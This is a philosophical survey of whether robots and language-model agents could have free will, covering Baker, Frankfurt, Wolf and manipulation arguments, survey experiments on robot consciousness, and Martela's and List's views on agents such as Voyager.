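Baker thinks that when a computer prints "I", the word works only as a name, like "me" on a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is. Baker imagines a computer that correctly answers questions about itself and another computer when the answers call for names, but always answers as if it were the other computer when they call for "I".

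Baker also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective. Programs follow rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the realisation "that's me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but did not conclude that he had killed Laius. Baker infers that computers cannot lie, make promises or be malevolent, since these all require intentions.

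The faulty computer shows only that a machine can misuse the word "I". A machine can even be in a situation like Johnson's. Suppose robot 7, one of ten cleaning robots in a building, receives a message that robot 7's battery is low. It has no record of its own number, so it carries on cleaning. When its own battery sensor gives a low reading, it drives to the charger. To explain this behaviour, we have to distinguish the robot's information about robot 7 from its information about itself. Baker thinks we never need to make that distinction for a machine. She could answer that this is only a difference in wiring, not a perspective. But she accepts that nobody can list observable conditions that would be enough for a first-person perspective, so it is hard to see how she could rule one out. The point about Oedipus is also limited, because children do not get their first-person perspective by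 following a rule of inference. The absence of such a rule therefore does not show that no mechanism can produce a first-person perspective.

### Berkich on intentions and programming

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies that Baker requires too much for an intention. On Davidson's account, an action is intentional if a desire and a belief cause it in the right way, and the agent need not think "I shall do A". The belief must concern the agent's own action, but Berkich argues that the agent only needs to represent itself, not to be conscious of itself. His example is Thog, a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger, who would probably be caught if he had to think and endorse "I shall climb this tree" before climbing. Baker later allowed for a simpler kind of first-person perspective. A dog that wants a bone and knows where she buried it can reason from her own position without any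 concept of herself.

Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car whose wheels are controlled by notches in a plastic disk, so that each disk sends the car along a fixed route. But a robot with sensors is more like a car whose disk cuts new notches in itself when the car meets an obstacle. A robot that learns is like a car that adjusts the notches according to whether it is getting closer to its goal. A computer can also evolve programs by making altered copies of them and keeping the most successful, and then nobody may know how the final program works. Alan Turing had suggested something similar in 1950, in reply to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what we tell it. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

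The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity are a real example. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention-formation, but accepts that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a shorter argument that robots act. A robot raising its arm is different from a person lifting the robot's arm. Either the robot's intention makes the difference, or intentions are not what distinguish actions from mere movements. The robot acts in both cases, though in the second it may have no intentions.

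These replies show that many robots do things no programmer specified, but not that the robots' goals are their own. Mission control chose where the rovers should go, and the android's maker chose its desire to look after Tom.

### Original and derived agency

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, presents the objection as a problem about agency that parallels the one about derived intentionality. In their example, Ted, a paranoid survivalist, uses strings and pulleys to make a gun fire at anyone who opens his door. He then builds an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends and shoots anyone it doesn't recognise. It adds people to the database when it observes Ted talking to them normally. A substitute postman walks into the yard, and the robot kills him. We would scrap the robot and send Ted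 to a secure psychiatric hospital, as we would if the strings had fired the gun. The notes conclude that a designed machine has only derived agency, which comes from its designer or, if the machine learns, from whoever rewarded and punished it.

Ted's robot is a poor test because it lacks much more than an independent origin. It cannot understand what a postman is or consider a reason not to shoot, whereas the android can do both. Parents also reward and punish their children, but we do not conclude that the children's agency always belongs to the parents. *Machine Autonomy II*, from the same university, asks why we should think people are not also following a program written by evolution and their surroundings.

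In *The Importance of Free Will*, Susan Wolf (1981) imagines an android that seems human in every way, but a programmer decides everything it thinks and does, from moment to moment if necessary. She asks whether it would be rational to resent the android or feel grateful to it. Philosophers call such feelings "reactive attitudes" and contrast them with the "objective attitude" that a mechanic takes to a car. Wolf concludes that only the objective attitude fits the facts. The android may choose its actions, and its choices may follow thoughts that sound like reasons, but it does not ultimately control its values, personality or actions.

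The Texas A&M notes argue that Wolf's android is a remotely operated vehicle, like those that explore the ocean floor, so it makes sense to resent the android because this amounts to resenting its operator. According to the notes, if the programmer instead wrote a program and left, and the android still behaved exactly like a person, there would be no reason to take the objective attitude to it. This conclusion is hasty, because Wolf's argument depends on who controls the android's values, which we may not be able to tell from its behaviour. But the notes are right that operating an android from moment to moment differs from choosing its desires once and then leaving it alone.

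### Frankfurt's higher-order desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that free will depends on how a person's desires relate to one another, not on whether the person chose their original desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, in order to understand them, without wanting to take it.

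Frankfurt is mainly interested in what he calls second-order volitions, a stronger kind of second-order desire. People have one when they want a particular desire to move them to act. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions. It may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons.

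He illustrates the theory with three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

- **The unwilling addict** wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. It always loses, so his will is not free.
- **The wanton addict** may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which of them wins. He lacks free will because there is no will that he wants to have.
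- **The willing addict** is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free either, since the craving would win even if he wanted it to lose. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it, because he is acting on the desire that he wants to act on.

For Frankfurt, free will is the freedom to have the will one wants. Suppose the android wants both to look after Tom and to read, and acts on whichever desire is stronger. If it has no preference about which desire moves it to act, it is what Frankfurt calls a wanton.

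The maker could also give the android a preference for acting on its desire to look after Tom. If the android would act on that desire whatever it preferred, it is like the willing addict. But if the maker built it to act on whichever desire it preferred to act on, it would have free will on Frankfurt's account, even though the maker chose its preference.

Frankfurt thinks a person could have free will whether or not determinism is true, and that someone else could be responsible for the person's having it. He says that if someone had deliberately addicted the willing addict, both of them might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. By the same reasoning, the android and its maker could both be fully responsible for how it treats Tom.

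Gary Watson, who reprinted the essay in his collection *Free Will* (1982), doubts that Frankfurt's account is enough. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions citizens to enjoy their place in society, and they too might have the desires they want to have. Compulsion makes people's desires conflict with the desires they want to have, but successful indoctrination leaves no such conflict.

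Watson also asks why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are just more desires. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises about whether to want it. But the android's maker could install this decisiveness too. Watson instead distinguishes what people value from what they merely want. A maker could choose an android's values as easily as its desires, though, and Watson acknowledges that the problem about origins applies to his own account as well.

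### Plum and Ernie

Two well-known thought experiments suggest that if the android is not free because someone else chose its desires, people may not be free either, for the same reason. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes both. The debate is mostly about moral responsibility, but the people in these cases generally know what they are doing, so if they are not responsible, it would have to be because they are not free.

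In Derk Pereboom's argument, Professor Plum kills a woman called White in four different cases. Each time he meets the usual compatibilist conditions, including responding to reasons and acting on desires that he endorses. Only the source of his selfish reasoning changes, and three of the four cases resemble a kind of machine:

| Case | Why Plum reasons so selfishly | Similar machine |
|---|---|---|
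| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he thinks about what to do | Wolf's android |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | An android whose maker chose its desires and left |
| 3 | He grew up in a society that made him selfish | A robot that learned from rewards chosen by people |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world, with no manipulator | None, since every robot has a maker |

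Kristin Mickelson quotes an earlier version of the first case in which the neuroscientists both created Plum and controlled him by radio, so he was almost an android.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and if determinism is true, we are all in that position. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond his control determine his decision in every case.

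In Alfred Mele's example, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and exact present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about. She does not interfere during his life. Many people feel that Ernie is not responsible for what he does. But an ordinary zygote that happened to have the same properties would have grown into someone just like Ernie, who would have acted in the same way.

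Some versions of the problem remain even if determinism is false. De Marco and Cyr adapt another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators replace a kind woman's values with a killer's while she sleeps. The next day, it is open until the last moment whether she will kill one neighbour, kill another or faint. She kills the first, and many people would still say she is not responsible.

### Accepting that the manipulated agent is responsible

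Some compatibilists accept that manipulated agents can be responsible, which philosophers call a "hard-line" reply. Frankfurt later wrote that how freely someone acts does not depend on how the conditions that led to the choice came about. On this view, the android is free if its desires, preferences and abilities are related in the right way now, regardless of who chose them. Genes and upbringing do not take away people's freedom either, unless they leave people with an impairment such as a compulsion.

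Michael McKenna defends this kind of reply in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). As De Marco and Cyr explain, he reverses Pereboom's argument. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to think that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case, the ordinary deterministic one. If none of the differences between the cases matters, that person should keep an open mind about the first case too. McKenna adds that our intuitions developed in ordinary life and may be unreliable about secret neuroscientists. In real life, people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, for example when they become parents or have a religious conversion, and we usually still hold them responsible.

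McKenna's reversal shows that Pereboom's argument need not persuade someone who starts out undecided, but it does not show that Plum is responsible. The hard-line view also has an implication that is hard to accept, which is clearest in Mele's story of Sally. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was younger, but he had mixed feelings about it and freely set out to get rid of them. Sally wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, finds that it fits her new values, and kills him that afternoon. If only her present state of mind matters, Sally acted as freely as Chuck did. McKenna has suggested that such a victim is just as responsible as Chuck for the killing but, unlike him, is not responsible for the character that led to it.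 The android would at first be in the same position, responsible for what it did to Tom but not for the character that led to it.

We may excuse Sally only because we are angry with the psychologists. To test this, philosophers have imagined a case in which a freak electromagnetic storm, rather than a team of psychologists, changes a woman called Natalie in the same way. If Natalie still seems not to be responsible, anger at a manipulator cannot explain why.

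### Looking for a relevant difference

Other compatibilists give a "soft-line" reply, saying that at least some manipulated agents lack something ordinary people have. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes Fischer's version, which requires that the mechanism behind an action be the person's own. In the first case, Plum is not responsible because neuroscientists interfere directly, so the mechanism is not his own. But Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in the second case, where they did all their work at the start of his life. On this view, Wolf's android is not responsible, but an android whose maker chose its desires and then left it alone could be. People could likewise be responsible despite their genes and early upbringing.

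Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it acquired its values and abilities to reach a different conclusion. They argue that even if engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions, higher-order desires and the ability to examine its values critically, it might still not be responsible, because having been engineered would undermine its autonomy. Giving the android better higher-order desires would not help, since its maker would have engineered those too.

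Explaining exactly what is wrong with the android's history is difficult. The obvious problem with Sally's history is that the psychologists destroyed the values she had developed and bypassed her ability to judge the new ones. But the android had no earlier values to destroy, and neither did Ernie. De Marco and Cyr point out that Diana finished her work before Ernie was born, so nobody bypassed abilities he had already developed. If a history like the android's rules out responsibility, it is hard to see how Ernie could be responsible.

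A defender of the soft-line reply could say that Diana's intention makes the difference, because nobody planned ordinary people's genes. This would exclude the android as well. But it would not explain why Natalie seems not to be responsible, since the storm had no intentions. It would also make freedom depend on a fact that might have no effect on the agent's life. Suppose Diana recorded in a sealed note whether she had created Ernie with a plan for what he would do. We could know everything about how Ernie thinks and acts and still have to open the note to find out whether he was free. The distinction would be awkward for people too, because many parents deliberately try to shape their children's values.

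It seems more promising to look at what happens after the agent's life begins. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he begins to question what he is doing, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They doubt we can easily imagine a robot doing the same. If the android could never question its desire to look after Tom, it would lack an ability the soldier's son has, whoever chose the desire. If it could question the desire, and sometimes gave up desires it could not justify, its maker's choice would matter less over time. Its maker would still have chosen the standards by which it first judged its desires, but the soldier's son also got his first standards from his genes and upbringing, and few people would credit his father with his change of heart.

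## Humanoid robots in surveys, with and without feelings

An android that could question its desires and give some up might still feel nothing. If Tom fell ill, it would call a doctor and sit up with him all night, but it would not feel worried, or relieved when he recovered. Philosophers call felt experience, such as pain, colour or joy, phenomenal consciousness. Some think a being without it cannot have free will, however well it reasons. Researchers have also asked what the public thinks about this, usually by describing robots that behave exactly like people and varying whether the robots feel anything.

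### Caring as a condition of free will

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, point out that philosophers and scientists with very different views assume that free will requires consciousness, but rarely explain why. When they do, they usually link the two indirectly, by arguing that free will requires deliberation and that people need consciousness to deliberate. This argument would not rule out free will in a robot that could deliberate without feeling anything.

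Nahmias and colleagues propose a more direct connection:

1. Things can matter to a free agent.
2. Something matters to an agent only if the agent can feel good or bad about how it turns out.
3. Feeling good or bad requires phenomenal consciousness.
4. Therefore an agent without phenomenal consciousness does not have free will.

They support the second premise with Chandra Sripada's account of caring. On this account, people who care about something have a basic motive that many of their other desires serve. They want to keep this motive and would feel a loss if it changed. Their emotions also depend on how well the things they care about are doing. If Paul cares about children in Sudan and their situation gets worse, he is liable to feel sadness or despair. Frankfurt, who started with higher-order desires, also emphasised caring in his later work.

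The second premise is most open to doubt, because much of Sripada's description concerns what caring makes people do, and the android could do the same. Looking after Tom could be its most basic goal, it could resist attempts to remove that goal, and it could drop everything else when Tom got worse. Tom would then matter to the android in that what happened to him governed its behaviour, but it would not suffer if he died. Nahmias and colleagues need to show that free will requires the kind of mattering that involves feeling. Dennett, whom they quote, doubts this. He argues that creatures without consciousness could evaluate themselves rationally and respond to reasons, and that freedom seems to depend on these abilities.

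The argument also excludes some conscious beings. Someone who saw colours and heard music but was never pleased or upset by anything would have phenomenal consciousness, yet nothing would matter to them. The proposed condition is therefore the ability to feel emotions.

The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) discusses a similar dispute about whether a robot without sensations could mean what it says. If C-3PO from *Star Wars* reliably reported what it detected and did what it said it would do, we would act on its words as we act on other people's. Some philosophers would still hesitate to say that it meant what it said, because it would never have the feeling of meaning it. The essay treats requiring that feeling as a choice about how to use the phrase "means what it says". One could say the same about requiring feelings for "cares", but the choice could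 still matter. If Tom learned that the android had never felt anything for him, he might reasonably think differently about their years together.

### List's reply

List holds that consciousness is neither sufficient nor necessary for free will. It is not sufficient because a being could have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. To show that it is not necessary, he uses the philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves just like a person but feels nothing. It could still have goals, alternatives and control over its actions, which are his three conditions for free will. Free will and consciousness may occur together in people and other complex animals, but List regards this as a fact about biology and not part of what free will is.

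Nahmias and colleagues agree with List that consciousness is not sufficient for free will, since they also think reasoning and self-reflection are crucial. They disagree with his view that a zombie, which lacks consciousness, could have free will. That view follows easily from his definition of free will, which deliberately leaves out consciousness. List prefers "thin" definitions with few built-in assumptions, but accepts that free will would require consciousness if intentional agency did, as some philosophers believe.

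A supporter of the caring argument can object that the definition requires too little. List could answer that whatever is missing belongs to moral responsibility, which he treats separately. Resentment plausibly makes little sense towards a being that cannot feel guilt, even if it chooses what it does. If ordinary people think this way, learning that a robot feels nothing should make them less willing to blame it but no less willing to say that it has free will.

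### Shepherd's robot and the wallet

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Joshua Shepherd asked 179 adults to imagine humanoid machines that only an X-ray could distinguish from people. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that the machines do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!" In the story that follows, a machine called Sal notices that a man has left his wallet on a café table, and either returns it or steals it.

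Participants rated their agreement that Sal acted of his own free will on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the nonconscious one, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no detectable difference to the ratings. Ratings of Sal's responsibility, control and decision followed much the same pattern, so these participants did not separate free will from responsibility as List's answer would suggest.

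When asked whether it made sense to suppose that Sal behaved just like a human without being conscious, 73% of participants agreed at least slightly. This gives some support to List's use of the zombie, although a sizeable minority disagreed.

The description of the nonconscious machines denied them conscious deliberation as well as feelings, which is a weakness. Some participants may have concluded that Sal had not really thought about what to do. That would be a reason to deny him free will even if feelings were irrelevant.

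Shepherd also compared consciousness with character, which matters more on theories like Frankfurt's. In one experiment, a man called Jim loses money to Larry at darts and punches him on the nose. Jim has a neurological condition that leaves him without conscious control of his left hand. In some versions he is violent and proud of it, with "KILL" tattooed on his fist, while in others he gives money to pacifist organisations. The average ratings of his free will, again out of 6, were as follows:

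| Hand that threw the punch | Violent Jim | Peaceful Jim |
|---|---|---|
| Right, under conscious control | 5.80 | 5.37 |
| Left, not under conscious control | 2.91 | 2.14 |

Conscious control made a much bigger difference than whether the punch suited Jim's values. However, some participants may have thought that Jim's left hand had acted and Jim had not. In another experiment, Jim could control his hand but could not consciously see Larry. Consciousness had a smaller effect in this case, and participants tended to agree that Jim acted freely even when he could not consciously see Larry.

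### The two studies by Nahmias and colleagues

Nahmias and colleagues adapted Shepherd's story and left out the sentence about deliberation. Their first study analysed answers from 324 students at Georgia State University. Some read about humanoid robots that learned from experience, some about robots preprogrammed with everything they needed, and some about humans.

Every version described the same behaviour. One character yells when a car door slams on its hand, and another gently frees a dog's paw from a grate. A third stands in a shop holding two kinds of cereal before choosing the Corn Flakes. The students then rated statements from 1 to 7. Eight were about free will, such as whether the robots could make choices, do otherwise and control their actions. Other groups of statements were about responsibility, emotions, sensations, reasoning and understanding other minds.

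The students rated the robots lower than the humans on every measure, even though both did the same things. The published statistics imply a gap in free will ratings of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. The robots' averages were near the middle of the scale, so many students were probably unsure. Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences gave them higher free will ratings, but this does not show that the belief raised the ratings, because the students formed that belief themselves.

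The second study therefore directly varied whether the robots were described as conscious. Some students read that the robots "actually feel pain, see colors, and experience emotions", and others that they just appear to do so. The results below use the statistic F, which compares variation between groups with variation within them. With the 278 students analyzed, F must exceed about 3.88 for a difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

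| What the students rated | F | Higher for conscious robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensations | 22.03 | Yes |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and sadness | 13.73 | Yes |
| Moral emotions, such as guilt and pride | 6.89 | Yes |
| Free will | 3.89 (p = .05) | Yes, but only just |
| Understanding other minds | 2.36 | No detectable difference |
| Moral responsibility | 0.80 | No detectable difference |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.55 | No detectable difference |

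Free will ratings differed by 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is far smaller than Shepherd's effect. The missing sentence about deliberation may partly explain this, though the studies also differed in their participants and questions.

Consciousness raised ratings of free will but had no detectable effect on ratings of responsibility, which is the opposite of what List's answer would lead us to expect. We can't conclude much from this contrast, because the effect on free will was so close to the threshold for statistical significance that the two results may not really differ.

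In both studies, whether the robots learned or were preprogrammed made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because Perry, Dretske and Farnsworth all thought learning was important. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may already imagine robots as fully preprogrammed, and that a few sentences are not enough to change this.

### Emotions as the explanation

Nahmias and colleagues next asked why the conscious robots received more free will. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some other factor. In this case, describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of their moral emotions by 0.40 of a point. Each extra point for moral emotions went with 0.37 of a point more free will, other things being equal. This route therefore accounts for 0.40 × 0.37, or about 0.15 of a point. The other routes work in the same way:

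- Basic emotions: 0.59 × 0.19 ≈ 0.11
- Sensations: 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.04

Together, the three routes account for almost all of the 0.31 difference. The contribution of sensations was not statistically significant, although the description had changed beliefs about sensations more than beliefs about emotions. Nahmias and colleagues take this as support for the caring argument, because being able to feel emotions suggests that outcomes matter to the robot.

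The conclusion depends partly on correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned students to a description but not to a belief about the robots' emotions. A student who tends to see robots as human-like might give high ratings for both emotions and free will without either belief causing the other. Beliefs about freedom may also affect beliefs about consciousness. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* tests whether people's views about humanoids' free will help explain a link between indeterminism and consciousness. A better test of the caring argument would describe one group of robots as having emotions but no sensations, and another as having sensations but no emotions.

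The participants in both studies were students with an average age of about 20, and more than two thirds were women. The researchers removed around two fifths of the 474 people in the second study. Some had missed attention checks or given incomplete answers. Others had read that the robots' experiences did not affect their behaviour, which was hard to get across. The main result was also borderline, so the study gives only weak evidence that emotions are what people look for.

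### Choice, souls and the word "conscious"

Other experiments suggest that the ability to choose matters when people judge whether something has free will. Brown University (2014) describes two by Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle. In the first, each of 197 volunteers read about one of five characters who broke rules: an ordinary human, a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The volunteers generally thought that both humans had souls but that only the ordinary one had free will. They thought the cyborg had free will but no soul.

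Whether the character could choose intentionally and was free from others' control best predicted judgements of free will and blame. In the second experiment, with 124 volunteers, belief that a character had a soul contributed only 7% to predicting judgements of free will, and nothing to predicting blame. This is good evidence that people do not reserve free will for beings with souls. It is weaker evidence against the caring argument, because the cyborg had a human brain and volunteers may have assumed that it could feel. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) add that people's general belief in free will does not affect their judgements of an immoral act, but their view of the person's capacity for choice does.

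Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019), in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, reach a similar conclusion from five experiments with 1,596 people, but add that the choice must be conscious. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, argue that in ordinary use "conscious" mostly means being awake, aware and in control. If they are right, participants who read that a robot is not conscious may infer that it does not know what it is doing. Their answers would then be weak evidence about whether people think free will requires felt experience.

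Sytsma and Snater asked 886 people from over 100 countries to imagine a duplicate of themselves. For some it was an exact physical copy, while for others it was an android controlled by a perfect computer simulation of their brain. Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials* give these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| The duplicate would... | Android | Physical copy |
|---|---|---|
| have free will | 4.35 | 4.62 |
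| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |

After a correction for testing 25 statements at once, ratings of the two duplicates differed significantly only for feeling pain, being alive and deserving human rights. Participants were therefore more doubtful that the android felt pain, but not clearly more doubtful that it had free will. However, the gap in free will ratings was 0.27 of a point, almost as large as the 0.31 that Nahmias and colleagues found on a scale of the same length, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions.

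These participants were also fairly generous to the android, perhaps because it was a copy of themselves. Astobiza (2023) studied public beliefs about machines in general in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, and List describes the answer on free will as broadly negative.

### Children and users of chatbots

Young children are more willing than adults to say that robots can choose. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes an experiment in which five- to seven-year-olds and adults heard about a robot programmed to play science games. When the science game was broken, children expected the robot to play a history game instead, against its programming, but adults did not. When playing the science game would make another child cry, about half the children expected the robot to switch. Adults expected a human to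 switch, but not the robot.

In another study, children heard that someone had programmed a Roomba to clean the bedroom, and were asked whether it could choose to clean the kitchen instead. Four- to seven-year-olds were more likely to say yes than eight- to eleven-year-olds. Children's beliefs about people change in the opposite direction: four-year-olds tend to think a person cannot resist tempting food, while older children think people can. Flanagan and Kushnir suggest that children may learn to see programming as a constraint. They also note that the studies compared different children at one point in time, so children who grow up with interactive machines may not change their minds in the same way.

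Surveys about language models have mostly asked about consciousness rather than free will. The Sentience Institute reports that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. The University of Waterloo describes a survey of 300 people in the US in which those who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using a chatbot may make it seem conscious, or people who see it that way may use it more.

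*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that over 90% of 123 respondents thought AI could be conscious in some way. This figure includes everyone who did not choose "completely unlikely", the lowest of five ratings, so it overstates how many people seriously expect conscious AI. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises a wider range of studies, in which people credit AI systems with a moderate ability to plan and act but little ability to feel.

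*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) finds that people judge a machine more as they would a person when they see more agency in it, but not when they see more experience, meaning the capacity to feel. If feelings mattered most to people, seeing more experience should have the same effect. The finding concerns moral judgements in general, not free will, but it fits the work on choice better than it fits the caring argument.

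### Saying that a robot "wants" something

People also talk about much simpler robots as if they had minds. A family watching its robot vacuum might say that it wants to go to the kitchen. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that researchers often infer too much from such remarks. In many studies, participants look at pictures of a robot and choose between a description that mentions mental states and one that does not. Researchers treat choosing the mental description as a sign that the person has adopted Dennett's intentional stance. But that stance also requires assuming that the robot will act rationally on its beliefs and desires.

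Suppose a robot vacuum's battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, where its charger is. An owner who expects it to behave rationally will predict that it is going to recharge, and may move a bin blocking the charger. Someone else might say the vacuum "wants" to recharge but have no idea whether it will act sensibly to do so. Similarly, a pedestrian might think a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting people and still not trust it to stop.

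People can also expect something to behave rationally without attributing any desires to it. We can treat a thermostat as having the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range, and work out what it should do, without supposing that it wants anything. Datteri therefore thinks researchers should also ask what people expect a robot to do and why.

The remark about the kitchen is even weaker evidence of a belief in free will. The family might say that the vacuum wants to go there, but also that it feels no desire and that its program gives it no choice.

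### What the surveys can settle

Shepherd gives two reasons for philosophers to take ordinary judgements seriously. First, philosophers often support their theories with intuitions they think most people share, and surveys can test whether people do share them. Second, people use the idea of free will when they praise and blame one another, so a theory that ignores ordinary use may be about something else.

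This poses some difficulty for List, who says his three conditions are meant to capture a commonsense understanding of free will. If people consistently denied free will to robots that met all three conditions but felt nothing, he would have to explain why they were mistaken or accept that his definition departs from common sense. He does not have to do either on the present evidence, because Shepherd's large effect may partly reflect deliberation, the effect in the study by Nahmias and colleagues was small, and participants may not have understood "conscious" as philosophers do.

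Surveys cannot show whether any actual robot has feelings. Researchers who wanted to vary a robot's feelings told participants whether it had any. Agreement among participants would not prove that free will requires feeling either, since Shepherd accepts that good arguments or other evidence can outweigh a common intuition. The android sits up with Tom and can question its own goals, so supporters of the caring argument would still have to explain what it cannot choose or control because it feels nothing.

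## Language-model agents under all the criteria

Nobody has built an android like the one that looks after Tom. The closest existing systems are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model plans and takes actions using memory and tools. Most have no body, but they can write about their plans, and some work for many hours without a person stepping in. At least one philosopher has argued that language-model agents already have free will.

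### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes a text and calculates how probable each possible next word is. Other software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer appears one word at a time. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the words that came next in the training texts. Further training rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly.

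A model keeps no record of its earlier conversations. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. To turn the model into an agent, engineers give it something like those notes, along with tools such as a web browser. If someone asks an agent to book the cheapest train to Vienna on Friday, it works roughly like this:

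1. The software gives the model the request, any saved notes and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a plan and then a command for one of the tools.
3. The software runs the command and adds the result, such as a timetable, to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and writes the next command. If the train is full, it may write a new plan.
5. The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, or when it runs out of time.

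A language-model agent senses, compares and acts, as a thermostat does, but it also has a written goal and a written plan, both of which can affect what it does next. Some agents draft several plans, evaluate each one and follow the best. If the written comparison actually determines what the agent does, this seems to meet John McCarthy's condition for free will, that a system compare the results of its possible actions.

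Voyager, an agent from 2023, played Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build things. It used the language model GPT-4 to propose its own next task and write a short program to carry it out. It saved the programs that worked and could reuse them in later ones.

### Martela's argument

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that Voyager has "functional free will". His other example is Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He contrasts functional free will with "physical free will", the ability to alter physical chains of cause and effect, which these agents may lack (Ethical Psychology, 2025).

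Martela goes through List's three conditions in turn, and it is easy to see how Voyager might meet them:

1. Intentional agency: Voyager sets itself a task, such as making a pickaxe, and writes a program for it.
2. Alternative possibilities: Voyager could look for food instead. According to ZME Science, Martela counts such options as real if the system has something like deliberation or foresight.
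3. Causal control: if Voyager had set itself a different task, it would have written a different program.

The same reasoning applies to a drone that works out for itself how to carry out a mission. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that to understand the latest agents and predict their behaviour, we need to assume they have free will. He examined only these two systems, as The Debrief points out, but thinks the argument applies broadly to agents that use language models.

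Spitenik is an imaginary drone, so it can show only that a drone like it would have free will. Voyager is a stronger example. Its design makes the third step plausible, but only an experiment can show which of a model's internal states control what it does.

List is more cautious, offering criteria for free will in AI without claiming that any current system meets them. He also rejects the label "functional" free will because it may suggest a lesser form than "physical" free will. In his view there is no physical kind, for people or machines, since free will exists only at the level of agency.

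List also argues that a system that meets the first condition will usually meet the second. When we explain an action by the agent's intentions, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them against its goals and chose one. We also tend to ask why the agent did one thing instead of another, such as why a self-driving car drove on at a junction instead of stopping. But we can also ask why a thermostat left the furnace off instead of starting it, so being able to ask such a question does not show that the system made a choice. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether the system has beliefs and goals, and whether they control what it does.

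### Unstable answers

Rewording a question may change a language model's answer. Critics infer that the model has no stable beliefs and is only a "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 phrase for systems that produce statistically likely text.

List replies with an argument from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for good predictions, but accurate beliefs may help it make them. An accurate picture of the world helps a person get from Prague to Toronto, and it might also help a model predict a description of the journey. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

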